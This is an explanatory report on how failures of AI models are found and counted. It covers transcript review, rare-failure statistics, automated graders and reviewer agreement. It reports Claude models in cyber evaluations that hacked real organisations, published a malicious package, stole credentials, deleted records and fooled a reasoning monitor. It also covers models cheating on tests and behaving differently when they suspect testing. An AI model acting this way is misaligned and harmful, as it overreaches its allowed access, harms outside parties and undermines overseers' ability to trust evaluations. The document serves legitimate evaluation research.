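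In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The company's longer assessment in September added a fourth incident. In each test, the model had to find hidden text on a target machine. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but the test's builders had left the connection open by mistake.

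| Model | What it did | How Anthropic found out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database | Scan of about 141,000 transcripts |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Same scan |
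| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it concluded they were real | Same scan |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon the task | Later scan of transcripts that the first had left out |

Anthropic credits all four discoveries to a review of its records, not to an alarm or a victim's complaint. Such a review can therefore uncover serious failures that nobody noticed at the time. This doesn't show that people find more failures than automated tests do, because AI agents did much of the searching and Anthropic has not said how many hours its staff spent on it.

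The fourth incident happened in January but was not found until August. The first scan missed the incident because it covered only transcripts in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet, and it overlooked one set. Staff found that set while gathering records for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. People reading three transcripts an hour would have needed about three million hours to review the flagged ones alone. Claude reviewed them and found the same four incidents but no others as serious. Finding all four again is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic had designed the search to find incidents of that kind.

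Reading the transcripts established what the models had done more reliably than why they had done it. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely accepted this as the explanation for its actions. Anthropic's researchers later restarted the model from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. The model's actions did not meaningfully change as it became clearer that the systems were real, until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that the model was reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. A new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed this incident, because it also accepted the claim that nothing was real.

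Alarms sometimes catch this kind of behaviour first. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking exercise that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert.

### Turning a discovery into a test

Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no permitted solution. Anthropic built one after the incidents and can now run it on each new model. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about the results because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true in this exercise.

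An earlier AISI case study followed a similar order, using 6,390 attempts by nine models at hacking exercises. Researchers read a sample of failed attempts, noticed that some models had refused to try, and then wrote programs to look for refusals in the rest. One model did nothing but refuse in at least 30% of its attempts. It used the answer-submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, mostly to submit apologies. Its score counted these refusals as failures to solve the exercise, so the score didn't show how capable the model was.

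Writing a reliable check can take several rounds. In an example from Dubois and colleagues, researchers first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but many refusals contained neither. They then gave a language model definitions of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and its labels matched a researcher's on 99% of 400 transcripts. While comparing the labels, though, the researchers found that some agents had avoided the task by claiming it was impossible, so they widened one of the definitions.

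Labelling 400 transcripts also takes time. At five minutes each, it would add 33 hours to the cost of building the check.

Once a failure is defined, a program can count it across models. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope. It wrote a monitor to detect cheating, revised it to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases people had found by hand. Every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat, and more capable models did not consistently cheat more. The counts are minimums, since the monitor may miss some attempts. AISI staff still read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, to make sure cheating has not inflated it.

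The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also uses models to find cheating in its tests, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. People confirmed every successful cheat in the published figures, though NIST acknowledges that the reviewing models may have missed others. The models did best when NIST staff gave them concrete examples of what to flag and what to ignore, with a separate list for each benchmark. Somebody usually has to have seen the behaviour before they can write such a list.

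### How good the evidence for this sequence is

In these cases, people or models examined transcripts, found a new kind of failure, and wrote a check that could count it from then on. METR's researchers likewise added labels for behaviours they came across while reading, such as an agent writing answers directly into its code.

But these are anecdotes, reported by the organisations that made the discoveries. They don't show how often reading transcripts finds nothing new, or how many of the failures better automated tests would have caught. Dubois and colleagues say that much of what is known about analysing transcripts comes from informal experiments and anecdotal experience.

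Teams do not always begin by reading transcripts. METR found many of its cases by looking into unusual scores or searching for words such as "hack". Dubois and colleagues opened the transcripts in their example because the scores were unexpectedly low. An automated test had already shown that something was wrong, and people read the transcripts to find out what. To credit either method with a discovery, a team would have to record what first drew its attention to each new kind of failure, along with the hours spent on reading that found no failures.

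## Random failures and the number of outputs to examine

If a reviewer reads outputs for hours and finds no failures, the model may be safe, or a failure may not have appeared yet. The rarer the failure, the more outputs someone has to examine to tell these two cases apart, and the number soon exceeds what people can read.

### Faults that repeat and failures that may not

A fault in ordinary code usually causes a failure every time the program receives an input that triggers it. For example, if an online shop wrongly charges for delivery on an order of exactly $50, it does so on every such order. Littlewood and Strigini (2000) write in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that a program that has failed once on a particular input, including the program's state and the timing, will always fail on it until someone removes the fault. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* notes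 that some failures are hard to reproduce in practice, such as those that depend on what other programs are doing on the same computer.

A language model usually generates text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer 999 times and a harmful one once. This makes repairs much harder to check. A programmer who has corrected the delivery charge can run the $50 order again, and one correct result is usually enough. But if a prompt used to produce a bad answer 1% of the time, one good answer after retraining is almost no evidence that the repair worked, because the old model would have given one 99% of the time. It takes about 300 good answers in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is now below 1%.

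Code and models are more alike before anyone has found a failure. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software reliability also has to be expressed in probabilities, because nobody knows which inputs users will send next or which faults remain. With a model, chance affects both which prompt arrives and which answer the model gives.

### How many outputs a reviewer has to read

Let p be the probability that an output contains a given failure. The probability that one output is free of it is 1 − p, and the probability that n independent outputs are all free of it is (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

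chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, (1 − p)^n must equal 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, when p is small, the denominator is about −p, so n is about 3/p outputs.

At 60 outputs an hour, a reviewer must read 300 outputs, which takes 5 hours, to have about a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 1% of the time. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs, the reviewer must read 30,000 outputs, which takes 500 hours. By the same rule, a team that spends 60 hours reading 3,600 outputs and finds no failures can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,200.

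Higher confidence takes more outputs. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a safety system needs 4,600 tests without a failure to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Their earlier paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), shows that someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate and then sees a period without failures should expect only an even chance that the next equally long period will also be free of failures. After 3,600 clean outputs, there would be about a 50% chance of at least one failure in the next 3,600.

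These calculations assume that the outputs are independent, and repeating a few prompts can break that assumption. Suppose one prompt in 100 always produces a failure and the others never do. A reviewer who reads one answer to each of 300 different prompts has a 95% chance of seeing a failure, but only a 10% chance if the 300 outputs are 30 answers to each of ten prompts. If every prompt fails 1% of the time, the two plans are equally good. A team that doesn't know which case applies should start with many different prompts and repeat the ones that look suspicious.

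### Letting a grader choose what to read

Suppose a failure occurs once in 10,000 outputs, and an automated grader catches 80% of such failures but wrongly flags 1% of good outputs. On average, 30,000 outputs will contain three real failures, and the grader will flag 2.4 of them, along with about 300 good outputs. A person can read all the flagged outputs in 5 hours. The chance that they include at least one real failure is 1 − (1 − 0.00008)^30,000, or 91%. Without the grader, 5 hours of reading would have a 3% chance of finding one.

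The table varies the grader's false-alarm rate. The last column assumes that the reader notices 70% of the failures they read, about the share that testers noticed in the Maryland and NASA experiment.

| False-alarm rate | Outputs to read | Hours | Failures found per hour, perfect reader | Failures found per hour, reader who notices 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 302 | 5 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
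| 5% | 1,502 | 25 | 0.096 | 0.067 |
| 20% | 6,002 | 100 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
| No grader | 30,000 | 500 | 0.006 | 0.004 |

For rare failures, the grader speeds up the reader by a factor of roughly its catch rate divided by its false-alarm rate. In the example, that factor is 80% divided by 1%, or 80. Reducing false alarms from 1% to 0.1% therefore helps far more than raising the catch rate from 80% to 100%.

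Missing 30% of failures with both methods doesn't change which one finds more per hour; the comparison changes only if the miss rates differ. Someone reading 30,000 outputs that contain three failures will probably lose concentration, which favours the grader. But a reader who is used to false alarms may dismiss real failures. A grader with a 20% false-alarm rate makes reading four times faster. That advantage would disappear if the reader noticed 80% of failures when reading without the grader but only 20% among flagged outputs.

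Reading without a grader is also better when failures are common, because building a grader takes time. Suppose it takes 20 hours and the grader has a 1% false-alarm rate. If about 1 in 400 outputs is a failure, the two methods take equally long to reach a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 1 in 100 is a failure, a person needs 5 hours without the grader and just over 20 with it. If 1 in 10,000 is a failure, the person needs 500 hours without it and about 26 with it. A team that reuses the grader on later versions can spread the 20 hours across them, which makes the grader worth building for more common failures too.

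The grader's 80% catch rate could mean that it has an 80% chance of catching any failure, or that it always catches four of five equally common kinds and never catches the fifth. In the second case, grading more outputs will never reveal the fifth kind. Checking the unflagged outputs by hand is barely practical. In the example, about one in 50,000 of them is a failure, so a 95% chance of finding one would take 2,500 hours of reading. It is much easier to plant known failures among the outputs and see which ones the grader misses.

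### Why a red-teamer's yield says little about ordinary use

The value of p depends on the prompts. A red-teamer deliberately chooses prompts that make failures more likely, which is a good way to find failures but a poor way to estimate how often users will meet them. The rate in use is an average over all kinds of prompt:

failure rate in use = sum of (share of prompts of each kind × failure rate for that kind)

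Suppose a red-teamer finds a trick that works 20% of the time. At 60 attempts an hour, they see 12 failures an hour. If one in a million prompts from ordinary users contains the trick, it causes 0.2 failures per million prompts. Suppose also that 1% of ordinary prompts ask about drug doses and the model answers one in 1,000 of those wrongly, which is ten failures per million prompts. At 60 answers an hour, a reviewer of dose questions finds a failure about every 17 hours. The red-teamer sees 200 times as many failures per hour, even though dose questions cause 50 times as many failures in ordinary use.

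The trick still matters, because someone who wants to misuse the model could send it repeatedly. But the red-teamer's 20% and GPT-Red's 84% success rate both describe the danger from such a person, not from ordinary use.

Littlewood and Strigini warn that software test results predict reliability only if the test inputs are statistically representative of real use. The same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another if the sites use it differently.

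Researchers have started looking for ways to generate many realistic examples of a rare failure. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests such methods on models' unwanted behaviours. It measures how many runs of the model each method needs, how realistic its examples are and how much of the range of real failures they cover. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which runs the original model repeatedly, keeps the outputs that show the behaviour and trains a copy of the model on them. But the baseline needs real examples to train on, and these are slow to collect when p is very small.

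### Software also had rare failures

Many faults in ordinary software also cause failures only rarely. The best-known evidence is Edward Adams's 1984 study of IBM software, which Wagner cited on severity. According to Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, Adams analysed design errors that customers had reported between 1975 and 1980, and a third of the reports concerned faults that would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation.

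Customers could find such rare faults because there were many customers. A fault that causes one failure in 5,000 years on a single machine causes about one a year across 5,000 machines. Similarly, if a model answers a billion prompts a day, a failure that occurs once in ten million prompts will happen about 100 times a day.

Ladkin concludes that statistical testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures. He seems to confuse the share of faults with the share of failures, because faults that so rarely cause a failure cannot account for many failures. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, cite Adams for nearly the opposite point, that a small proportion of the remaining faults cause most failures in operation. The figures also call for caution, because Derek Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, describes the data set as tiny, though one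 of the few public ones that record how much people used the software.

Adams's finding complicates the case for reading code. An inspector can notice a faulty line whether it would cause a failure every day or once in 5,000 years, whereas a tester tends to find the frequent failures first. Inspection therefore has an advantage with rare faults that neither testers nor people who review a model's outputs have. But a count of faults found per hour treats a fault that almost no user would ever meet the same as one that causes failures every day.

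### Duplicates and falling returns

Testing finds failures more slowly as the frequent ones disappear. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a military-style command and control system, in which programmers fixed faults as they appeared. The first 40 failures took 6,380 units of running time to find. The last ten of the 130 failures took 17,879 units, or about 11 times as long per failure on average. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

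When nobody fixes failures during the search, as in most evaluations of a finished model, repeated findings of the same kind of failure add to the problem. Suppose a model has 111 kinds of failure: one occurs in 1% of outputs, ten each occur in 0.1%, and 100 each occur in 0.01%. The expected number of different kinds found is the sum of each kind's chance of appearing at least once in the outputs examined.

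| Outputs read | Hours | Failures seen | Different kinds | Different kinds per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 | 9 | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| 3,000 | 50 | 90 | 36 | 0.73 |
| 30,000 | 500 | 900 | 106 | 0.21 |

The reviewer sees 1.8 failures an hour throughout, but the detection rate falls to a sixth of its starting value because more and more of those failures are repeats. A study that watches a human reviewer for an afternoon and an automated suite for a month could make the human look better only because the human stopped sooner. A fair comparison would measure both after the same number of hours, or after the same number of different failures found.

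### Estimating what remains from the overlap

If two reviewers keep finding the same defects, there are probably few left. Biologists use this idea to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of a second catch have marks. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, researchers introduced the method to software inspection in 1992. For two reviewers, the basic formula is:

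estimated total = defects found by the first × defects found by the second / defects found by both

If one reviewer finds 12 defects and the other finds 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's defects, so their 10 are presumably half of the total. Together they found 16 different defects, which leaves about 4 undiscovered. The estimate from planted flaws works the same way, with the planted flaws replacing the first reviewer's defects.

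The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every defect is equally easy to find. The second assumption is usually false. Suppose a document has ten easy defects that every reviewer finds and 20 hard ones that each reviewer has a one-in-five chance of finding. Two reviewers would find about 14 defects each, with about 11 in common, and the formula would give an estimate of about 18 defects when there are actually 30.

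In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2001), Briand, El-Emam and colleagues tested several versions of the method on eight requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects each. NASA professionals had inspected the documents individually. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version was accurate enough to recommend with fewer than four inspectors. The version that Briand and colleagues preferred, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others, was typically 27% too low with three inspectors. It was more accurate with four or more, though individual estimates still varied widely.

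Before calculating anything, two people had to merge the inspectors' lists by hand, because inspectors had found the same defect in different places and described it differently. With model failures, there may be no right way to merge the lists. Suppose the two reviewers' 12 and 10 findings are prompts that made a model give bad medical advice. If only nearly identical prompts count as the same failure, the reviewers may have two in common, which gives an estimate of 60 failures in total. If the team instead sorts the findings into broad kinds, the first reviewer may have found five kinds and the second four of those five, which gives an estimate of five kinds in total. With code, a programmer can often tell whether two findings are the same defect by locating the faulty line, but a model has no such line, and there may be no clear boundary between one failure and another.

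Chance can also distort the estimate, because a second reviewer may try exactly the same prompt as the first and get a good answer. The two reviewers then have fewer failures in common, so the estimate rises even though the model hasn't changed. Easy defects lower the estimate, but the two errors don't necessarily cancel out.

The method works better if both reviewers read the same stored outputs and count each bad output once. If they find 12 and 10 bad outputs among 300, with six in common, they have found 16 between them. The estimated total is 20, so there are probably about four that neither found. The estimate is still too low if some bad outputs are harder to spot than others, and the reviewers have to agree on what counts as bad. It also covers only those 300 outputs, not how many kinds of failure the model has.

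### Forecasting failures before they appear

A test that finds no failures can still indicate how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to estimate how a model will behave when it receives far more prompts than anyone has tested.

They start with a behaviour that worries them and a sample of prompts like those they expect in use. For each prompt, they estimate the probability that the model's answer will show the behaviour, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of one harmful answer from the model's word probabilities. They then take the ten highest probabilities and extend the pattern among them to larger numbers of prompts.

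An invented example shows the kind of pattern they rely on. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros in the odds has halved, from eight to four. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a 1 in 100 chance and the riskiest of 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. A team that tested 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

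From the forecast probabilities, Jones and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one failure when each prompt gets one answer:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each prompt. The result can be high even when no single prompt is very risky, because many small probabilities add up.

In tests of whether models would give instructions for making dangerous substances, researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. They also used 1,000 test prompts to forecast the chance of at least one failure among up to 500,000 prompts in use. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for a simpler statistical method.

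The forecasts can also help a team divide its budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap model that could write many attacks and an expensive one that could write fewer. They chose the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When one option was more than 100 times better, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

The method does not discover new kinds of failure, since someone has to name the behaviour first. It also assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, and attackers can easily make that untrue by adapting to the model. Finally, it depends on automation. In one experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts. Reading those million answers at 60 an hour would take nearly 17,000 hours, so they used a program to search for a keyword instead.

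Jones and colleagues contrast forecasting with searching for the worst possible prompt. A search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and it can miss common ones if it covers the wrong prompts. A developer worried about deliberate attacks has good reason to use both methods.

### Error bars on failure rates

Rare failures produce small counts, which are very uncertain. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) includes a checklist with instructions for researchers to explain which sources of variation their error bars cover and to avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as a negative error rate.

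If 3 of 300 outputs fail, the usual textbook formula gives a failure rate of 1% plus or minus 1.1 percentage points, so the lower end is below zero. An exact calculation gives a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%. If none of the 300 fail, the textbook formula gives zero plus or minus zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. The rule of 3/n gives an upper limit of 1%.

The error bar also needs to account for differences between prompts. Suppose a team runs 30 prompts ten times each, and one prompt fails every time while the others never fail. If the team treats all 300 outputs as independent, the ten failures give an interval of about 1.6% to 6%. But repeating a prompt gives no information about other prompts. The team has seen one bad prompt out of 30, which gives an interval of about 0.1% to 17%.

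The same uncertainty affects comparisons between people and automated tests. Suppose a reviewer finds three failures in five hours and an automated suite finds six in the same time. The suite found failures twice as fast in this sample, but two equally fast methods would split nine failures at least this unevenly about half the time. A split of 28 to 14 would be reasonably good evidence of a difference. At these rates, finding that many failures would take about 23 hours with each method.

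## Failures that are hard to specify

Counts of model failures are uncertain partly because of chance and partly because they depend on who does the counting. People who inspected or tested code usually had a written specification. The text formatter in the Maryland and NASA experiment had to keep lines to 30 characters, so a line of 31 was wrong whatever the tester thought of it. Nobody has a comparable document for a language model's tone, honesty or advice. If a user asks whether to leave a secure job to start a business, one reviewer may find an encouraging answer supportive, while another may find it reckless and count it as a failure.

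### How often reviewers agree

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers read each of 1,000 attacks from Anthropic's crowd. The reviewers rated from 0 to 4 how well the attacker had made the assistant "say something bad". The measure of agreement was Fleiss's kappa, which allows for the fact that people sometimes agree by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

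A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa among the attacker and the three reviewers was 0.32 on the five-point scale, and 0.49 when ratings of 3 or 4 counted as success and all others as failure. It was 0.55 for the reviewers alone. Ganguli and colleagues called this poor to fair agreement.

The researchers had not defined "harmful", which probably explains some of the disagreement. Some may also have come from a lack of knowledge. A few attackers asked for instructions for building a bomb or making methamphetamine, and judging whether the answer would work requires some chemistry. An expert reviewer would help with those cases, though a better definition would not.

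An example with similar numbers shows how a kappa of 0.49 affects a detection rate. Suppose people make 200 attempts in 20 hours, and two reviewers each mark 70 of them (35%) as successful. The reviewers have 47 of these in common, and each marks 23 that the other does not. They agree on 77% of attempts and would agree on 54.5% by chance, so kappa is (0.77 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or 0.49.

| What counts as a failure | Failures | Failures per hour of attacking |
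|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers marked it | 47 | 2.4 |
| One chosen reviewer marked it | 70 | 3.5 |
| Either reviewer marked it | 93 | 4.7 |

The rule for settling disagreements changes the rate by a factor of two, which is more than the 80% lead that professional readers had over testers in the Maryland and NASA experiment. The two reviewers would also report the same rate, 3.5 failures per hour, while disagreeing about a third of the failures each had marked. A second review also takes time. If each reviewer spends two minutes per conversation, the rate is 2.6 failures per hour with one reviewer and 1.4 with two who must agree.

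### Newer ratings of harm

Agreement has been higher in some recent studies. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated harm on a five-point scale, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.799. Alpha measures agreement, as kappa does, and can count a one-step disagreement as less serious than a four-step one. It varied between models, from 0.818 for GPT-4o to 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5.

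If Claude gave few harmful answers, that alone could have lowered its alpha, even if people found its answers no more confusing than other models' answers. Suppose two reviewers agree on 96 of 100 outputs. Kappa is 0.92 if each marks 50 as harmful, but 0.58 if each marks only five, because two people who call nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time by chance.

This affects the failure count as well as the statistic. In the first case, the count is 48 if both reviewers must call an output a failure and 52 if one is enough. In the second, it is three or seven. The safer a model is, the more its failure count depends on a few disputed outputs, even when reviewers agree on almost every output.

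How much a dispute matters also depends on where it falls on the scale. The most common disagreement in the 2025 study was over whether an answer was a complete refusal or a harmless reply, and neither is a failure. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which covers eight model releases, found that people who disagreed about Claude models and GPT-5 were mostly one step apart, while disagreements about Mistral's models were larger. A one-step disagreement is enough to change the number of failures counted if it crosses the line between acceptable and harmful.

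Written definitions seem to help labellers agree a great deal more. For *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025), three people discussed the labels, extended the definitions and chose examples before labelling 1,000 answers to programming requests. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.95. One of the main remaining problems was that labellers overlooked a short warning inside a long answer, which is a reading mistake rather than a dispute about harm.

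But the three labellers also wrote the study. People who write a definition together will probably apply it in the same way, and outsiders could still think the definition is wrong.

### Criteria that change during review

Writing the definition first is harder than it sounds. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine people who work professionally with language models build automated checks. The usual task was to check a model that picked out the names in 100 tweets. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria and wrote several checks for each, some in code and some as instructions to a grading model. Meanwhile, the participants marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen kept the checks that best matched their marks.

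Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they had not expected, and the same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants started with the rule that everything the model extracted must be a proper noun, and marked an output as bad if it contained a single exception. After seeing how often exceptions occurred, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Some participants went back and changed earlier marks. One twice marked an output as bad, without believing that it was, just to be consistent.

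Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" to describe how people need criteria to judge outputs but also have to judge outputs to work out what their criteria are. Their study had only nine participants, working mostly on one task, so it can't show how common the problem is. It is plausibly worse when people are judging honesty or harm than when they are judging lists of names.

EvalGen gave two participants the same check, though they wanted different things. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one did not want the model to extract Nike at all, while the other wanted "Nike" without the hash sign. The check was a piece of code that looked for the hash sign, so it suited the second participant but would have passed outputs that the first considered wrong.

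This is a good reason to read outputs before writing tests. A team that starts with tests may spend hours automating a rule it will soon abandon, or write tests that reject good answers, as some coding benchmarks do. One participant, who had not read outputs first, said everyone should have to read at least 20. Twenty outputs are only enough to find common problems. A problem that affects 5% of outputs has a 64% chance of appearing among them, and one that affects 1% has an 18% chance.

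The same behaviour makes human counts unstable. Suppose a reviewer spends two hours on 100 outputs, of which 30 break the strict proper-noun rule and eight break the looser one. The rate is 15 failures per hour by the first rule and four by the second. If the reviewer changes rules halfway through and doesn't go back, they might count 15 failures in the first half and four in the second. That gives 9.5 per hour, which is wrong under both rules.

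### Language models as graders

A grading model can apply the same written rule to every output, but may apply it badly. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early finding that strong grading models agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat. People agreed with one another about as often, according to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026).

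In recent studies of specialist work, agreement between model graders and experts ranges from excellent to poor. In *SecRespond* (2026), three grading models and a security expert used the same marking scheme to assess how AI agents responded to break-ins. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.94, and their scores differed by no more than a point on 98% of the items. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026), three legal experts rated 200 cases, and the best of three graders agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other. GPT-4o did worse, possibly because it had seen less Chinese legal text.

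*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) reports much less encouraging results for models judging whether selected passages explained the outcome of a human rights case. Most of these graders reached a kappa of only 0.2 to 0.4 with a legal expert, and they often disagreed with one another about the same document. The study used 30 documents and open models such as Llama and Mixtral, so weak graders may partly explain the low agreement. But the question was also vaguer than whether an agent completed a step in a break-in response.

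Matching the level of agreement between people is a weak test of a grader when people disagree a lot. If two experts agree on 60% of outputs, a grader that agrees with each of them 60% of the time looks as good as an expert, even if the experts differ only on hard cases and the grader gets easy ones wrong. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), GPT-4 and the safety classifier Llama Guard agreed with four people as well as the people agreed with one another. The four people were co-authors and followed Llama Guard's own list of harms, which must have made agreement easier.

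*Who judges the judges?* (2026) lists known biases in graders, including biases towards answers in a particular position, longer answers, certain styles and the grader's own writing. The bias towards a grader's own writing may be shrinking. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, that model scored transcripts less than 0.2 points higher out of ten when told that Claude had written them. An older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed more favouritism. However, other research links this bias to how familiar the text is to the grader, which a test that changes only the stated author would not detect.

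### What it takes to check a grader

A grader can agree with human reviewers on most outputs and still give a very inaccurate failure count. Suppose people find 20 failures in 1,000 outputs, and a grader catches 15 of them but wrongly flags 45 good outputs. It agrees with the people on 95% of outputs, yet three-quarters of the 60 failures it reports are false. A grader that passed everything would agree on 98%. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is a better indicator of the problem, at about 0.36 for the first grader and zero for the second. But a team looking for failures mainly needs to know how many the grader misses and how many of its flags are wrong.

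Measuring how many failures a grader misses takes a lot of reading. If 1% of outputs are failures, a person who labels 60 an hour needs about 17 hours to label 1,000 outputs and find ten failures. If the grader catches eight of those, its true catch rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Finding 50 failures would take about 83 hours, and if the grader again caught 80% of them, the range would still be about 66% to 90%. Choosing a sample with a higher share of failures would save most of that time, provided that those failures resemble the ones in the outputs the grader will later check.

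The security expert in *SecRespond* graded ten attempts on each of 60 items. At two minutes each, grading all 600 attempts would take 20 hours, a third of the time for a team that has 60 hours. The team may also have to repeat the check, because Shankar and colleagues warn that a change to the model or its instructions can change people's criteria again.

### Could graders replace most human review?

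The results on written definitions and on graders suggest an argument for replacing most human review. If people can write a rule that three labellers apply almost identically, and a grader can apply a marking scheme almost as an expert would, there is little reason to pay people to mark thousands of outputs. Graders also cope better with changing criteria. When someone loosens the proper-noun rule, a grader can mark all 100 outputs again within minutes, so they are all counted under the same rule.

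Models can also review more material than people can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) relied on Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts, too many for any human team to read. People could still review the hard cases. *Who judges the judges?* proposes sending an output to a person when specialised graders disagree about it. If they disagreed on 10% of 10,000 outputs, a person spending one minute on each would need about 17 hours to review those, compared with 167 hours to review all of them.

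That arrangement fails when all the graders make the same mistake, because the output then never reaches a person. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared language models with a cheaper kind of grader and found that both were, in the words of its subtitle, "wrong in the same places". *SecRespond* similarly notes that the average of its three graders is reliable only if they do not share a bias.

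A more basic objection to relying on written principles is that they can be incomplete and open to dispute. Shankar's participants discovered what was missing from their lists by reading outputs, and a grader using the original list would have passed any failure it didn't cover. A principle such as "avoid insulting people" also leaves open who decides what is insulting. The political experiment with AdaTest showed that what counts as a valid failure can depend on which side the tester is on, and a grader trained to match the average reviewer would hide that disagreement.

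The evidence supports giving automated graders most of the marking once a rule is settled and the question is fairly concrete. There is much weaker evidence for letting them decide the rule. Because marking takes up most of the hours in a large review, graders could save most of the human time even if people still made every decision about what counts as a failure.

### Models that suspect a test

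Careful reviewers and good graders can't help much if a model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (November 2026) reported that Anthropic's assessment found its newest model more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

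Anthropic also looked for signs that the model suspected a test without saying so. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal workings examined each audit transcript, and a grader scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a specific choice by the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. He objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

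Testers can substantially underestimate a model's failure rate if it behaves better in conversations it treats as tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the conversations it treats as real and 2% of those it treats as tests. If it treats 43% of test conversations and no real ones as tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 6.6%, whether they type prompts by hand or run a stored suite. The rate in use will be 10%.

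The error can also go the other way, if a model takes more liberties because it believes that nothing is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people during a test at the UK AI Security Institute. In simulated repeats of the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation.
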